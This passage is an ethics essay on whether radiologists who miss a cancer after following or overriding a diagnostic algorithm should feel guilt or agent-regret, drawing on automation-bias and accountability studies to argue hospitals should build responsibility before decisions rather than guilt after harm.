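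The doctor's words therefore matter. In an apology that Lang and colleagues suggest, the radiologist explains that he relied on technology that rarely makes mistakes, and says he is responsible for the patient's health and "sorry to have failed in that charge". The explanation is honest and the sympathy is appropriate, but "failed in that charge" suggests that he neglected a duty. Anna could say instead that she noticed the patch, trusted the software because it is usually right when they disagree, and is deeply sorry her decision delayed the patient's treatment. Claiming a fault she didn't commit could put other patients at risk if the hospital then stopped looking for a problem with the software.

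The patient may be furious anyway. As Wojtowicz reports, Sussman and the philosopher Jordan MacKenzie argue that people who cause harm through no fault of their own should be prepared to put up with some resentment for the victim's sake. Anna can listen to an angry patient without immediately defending herself with statistics. But she doesn't have to agree that she was careless, and the hospital shouldn't treat the patient's anger as evidence that she was.

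### Should it feel worse to have overridden the algorithm?

Carla overrode a flag because she recognised an old scar, and her patient also turned out to have cancer. Her reasons were as good as Anna's, so neither should feel guilty. But it could still be fitting for Carla to feel more agent-regret than Anna.

One argument for this is that other people contributed to Anna's mistake. The developers' algorithm gave her the wrong answer, whereas it gave Carla the right one and she rejected it. If agent-regret should reflect how much of a harm was a person's own doing, Carla has more to regret.

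The argument on the other side begins with what people think when they feel agent-regret. According to *Reasons for Regret*, the central thought is "how much better if I had done otherwise", whereas Williams believed it was "how much better if it had been otherwise". Both radiologists can think this, because Carla could have acted on the algorithm's flag and Anna on her own suspicion, both of which were correct. Anna's regret could even be sharper in one respect, since without the algorithm she would have called her patient back, while Carla would still have cleared hers.

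Other people's contributions also don't make what Anna did any smaller. Suppose a mechanic with an excellent reputation botches a repair, the brakes fail, and the driver kills a child. The driver can be angry with the mechanic, but he still killed the child, and it would be strange if he felt half as bad because two people were involved.

So Anna and Carla should feel about the same amount of agent-regret, though they will replay different moments. If people who override algorithms feel worse on average, that may be partly because more of them, like Dana, have something to feel guilty about. Wolf thinks that when a person's fault leads to harm, guilt and agent-regret mix into a single feeling that the person can't separate. Someone in Carla's position may therefore find it hard to tell whether she feels guilty or just terribly sorry. It would help her if a colleague went through what she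 knew when she made the decision.

### Does feeling responsible make people more careful?

Even if Anna has no reason to feel guilty, her hospital might want its radiologists to feel responsible for every outcome because they would then watch the algorithm more closely. Psychologists first tested a version of this idea in flight simulators.

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment without any added accountability. Eighty students flew simulated flights in which they had to track a target, watch a set of gauges and respond to 100 events. Half had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students with it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 among students without it. It also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, even though they knew their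 other instruments were always right. Still, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall (about 89, versus 84).

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then used a similar simulated flight task to test whether accountability would reduce these errors. They made some students accountable for their overall performance, some for the accuracy of their decisions and some for narrower parts of the task, and compared them with students who weren't accountable. Students accountable for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer wrong instructions. Making people accountable for only a narrow part of the job may therefore not make them check the rest.

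Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable made no significant difference to their performance in a simulator. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and made fewer errors. This is some of the most relevant evidence for Anna's hospital, because it concerns what professionals actually felt. However, the researchers found the pattern only when they went back over their data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

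Newer results are mixed. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students made more errors with the less reliable aid only if they were not held accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 93 people assessed job candidates using a computerised dashboard. People checked the system's results more thoroughly if they learned that it could make errors, but not if they were told that they were responsible for the decision. Liu and Wu's physicians also did no better when they had full responsibility, but they did better when they got a reminder at the moment they disagreed with the AI.

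Wilkins finds surprisingly little research on accountability among people who work with automation. The existing studies don't show that guilt makes anyone more careful. The experimenters told people before a task that they would have to answer for it, or that the decision was theirs, but didn't make them feel guilty about harm they had caused without fault.

Checking also worked unusually well in the flight simulator, because a student could look at a gauge that was never wrong and know at once whether to follow the aid. Anna has no such gauge, so feeling more responsible might make her slower without making her more accurate.

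### What guilt and fear of blame can cost

Clinicians can suffer badly after a patient comes to harm. In 2000 the doctor Albert Wu coined the term "second victim" for doctors traumatised by their own errors. Patricia's experience shows how severe self-blame can be, although she was a driver and her case isn't evidence of how common such a reaction is among doctors. If Anna blamed herself in this way, she would suffer for something that wasn't her fault, and the patient would not benefit.

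Anna's guilt could harm her other patients, although acting on it might feel like taking more responsibility. If guilt made her stop using the algorithm, she would miss about 15 of every 100 cancers instead of 5. If it made her call back every woman whose scan worried her, far more healthy women would have unnecessary tests.

Fear of blame can also distort decisions before anything goes wrong. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountable people often try harder and decide better, but can decide worse when they try to anticipate what someone else would prefer. Hall (2015), a review of accountability research, lists other harms linked to accountability, including wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations.

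Suppose Carla expects to feel ten times as bad about missing a cancer after overriding the algorithm as after following it. Her patient with the scar has about a 0.3% chance of cancer, the same as Anna's. But clearing her would frighten Carla as much as following the algorithm and clearing a patient with a 3% risk. Carla may well protect herself at the patient's expense by calling her back for a test she doesn't need, because nobody would criticise Carla for following the flag. In a department that distrusted AI, a radiologist might do the same by ignoring the algorithm, if that were the easiest choice to defend.

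So a feeling can be fitting without being worth encouraging. If Dana's guilt makes her so anxious that she reads scans badly for a month, her colleagues should help her get past it without telling her that she did nothing wrong. A hospital that encouraged Anna to feel guilty, even to make her more careful, would be misleading her about what she had done. Agent-regret fits her case, but the hospital has no reason to make it as painful as possible. It should give her time to talk to the patient and to colleagues, and let her go back to work without feeling callous for doing so.

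### Before and after the decision

Much of what a hospital might hope to gain from guilt comes from the responsibility a professional feels before she decides. Anna can feel strongly responsible for knowing how accurate the algorithm is, looking at the older scans and reporting the algorithm if it starts behaving oddly. This feeling is fitting because she has those duties, and it can still change what happens to the patient.

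It also doesn't commit her to feeling guilty afterwards. The better she has carried out her duties, the less she has to feel guilty about if the patient is harmed anyway. The guilt a doctor shows is therefore a poor measure of how conscientious she is. A doctor who cared little about her duties could feel dreadful after a missed cancer, while one who took them very seriously could feel deep sorrow but almost no guilt.

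A hospital can encourage the earlier feeling without exaggerating anyone's fault. It can tell radiologists how often the algorithm is wrong and on which scans, and when they disagree with it, remind them that the decision is theirs. It can ask them for brief reasons in difficult cases, whether they follow the algorithm or override it. After a missed cancer, it can ask Anna what she knew and what she checked. If her answers are good, she doesn't have to think of herself as a careless doctor, though she still has to face the patient and may always wish that she had trusted her suspicion.
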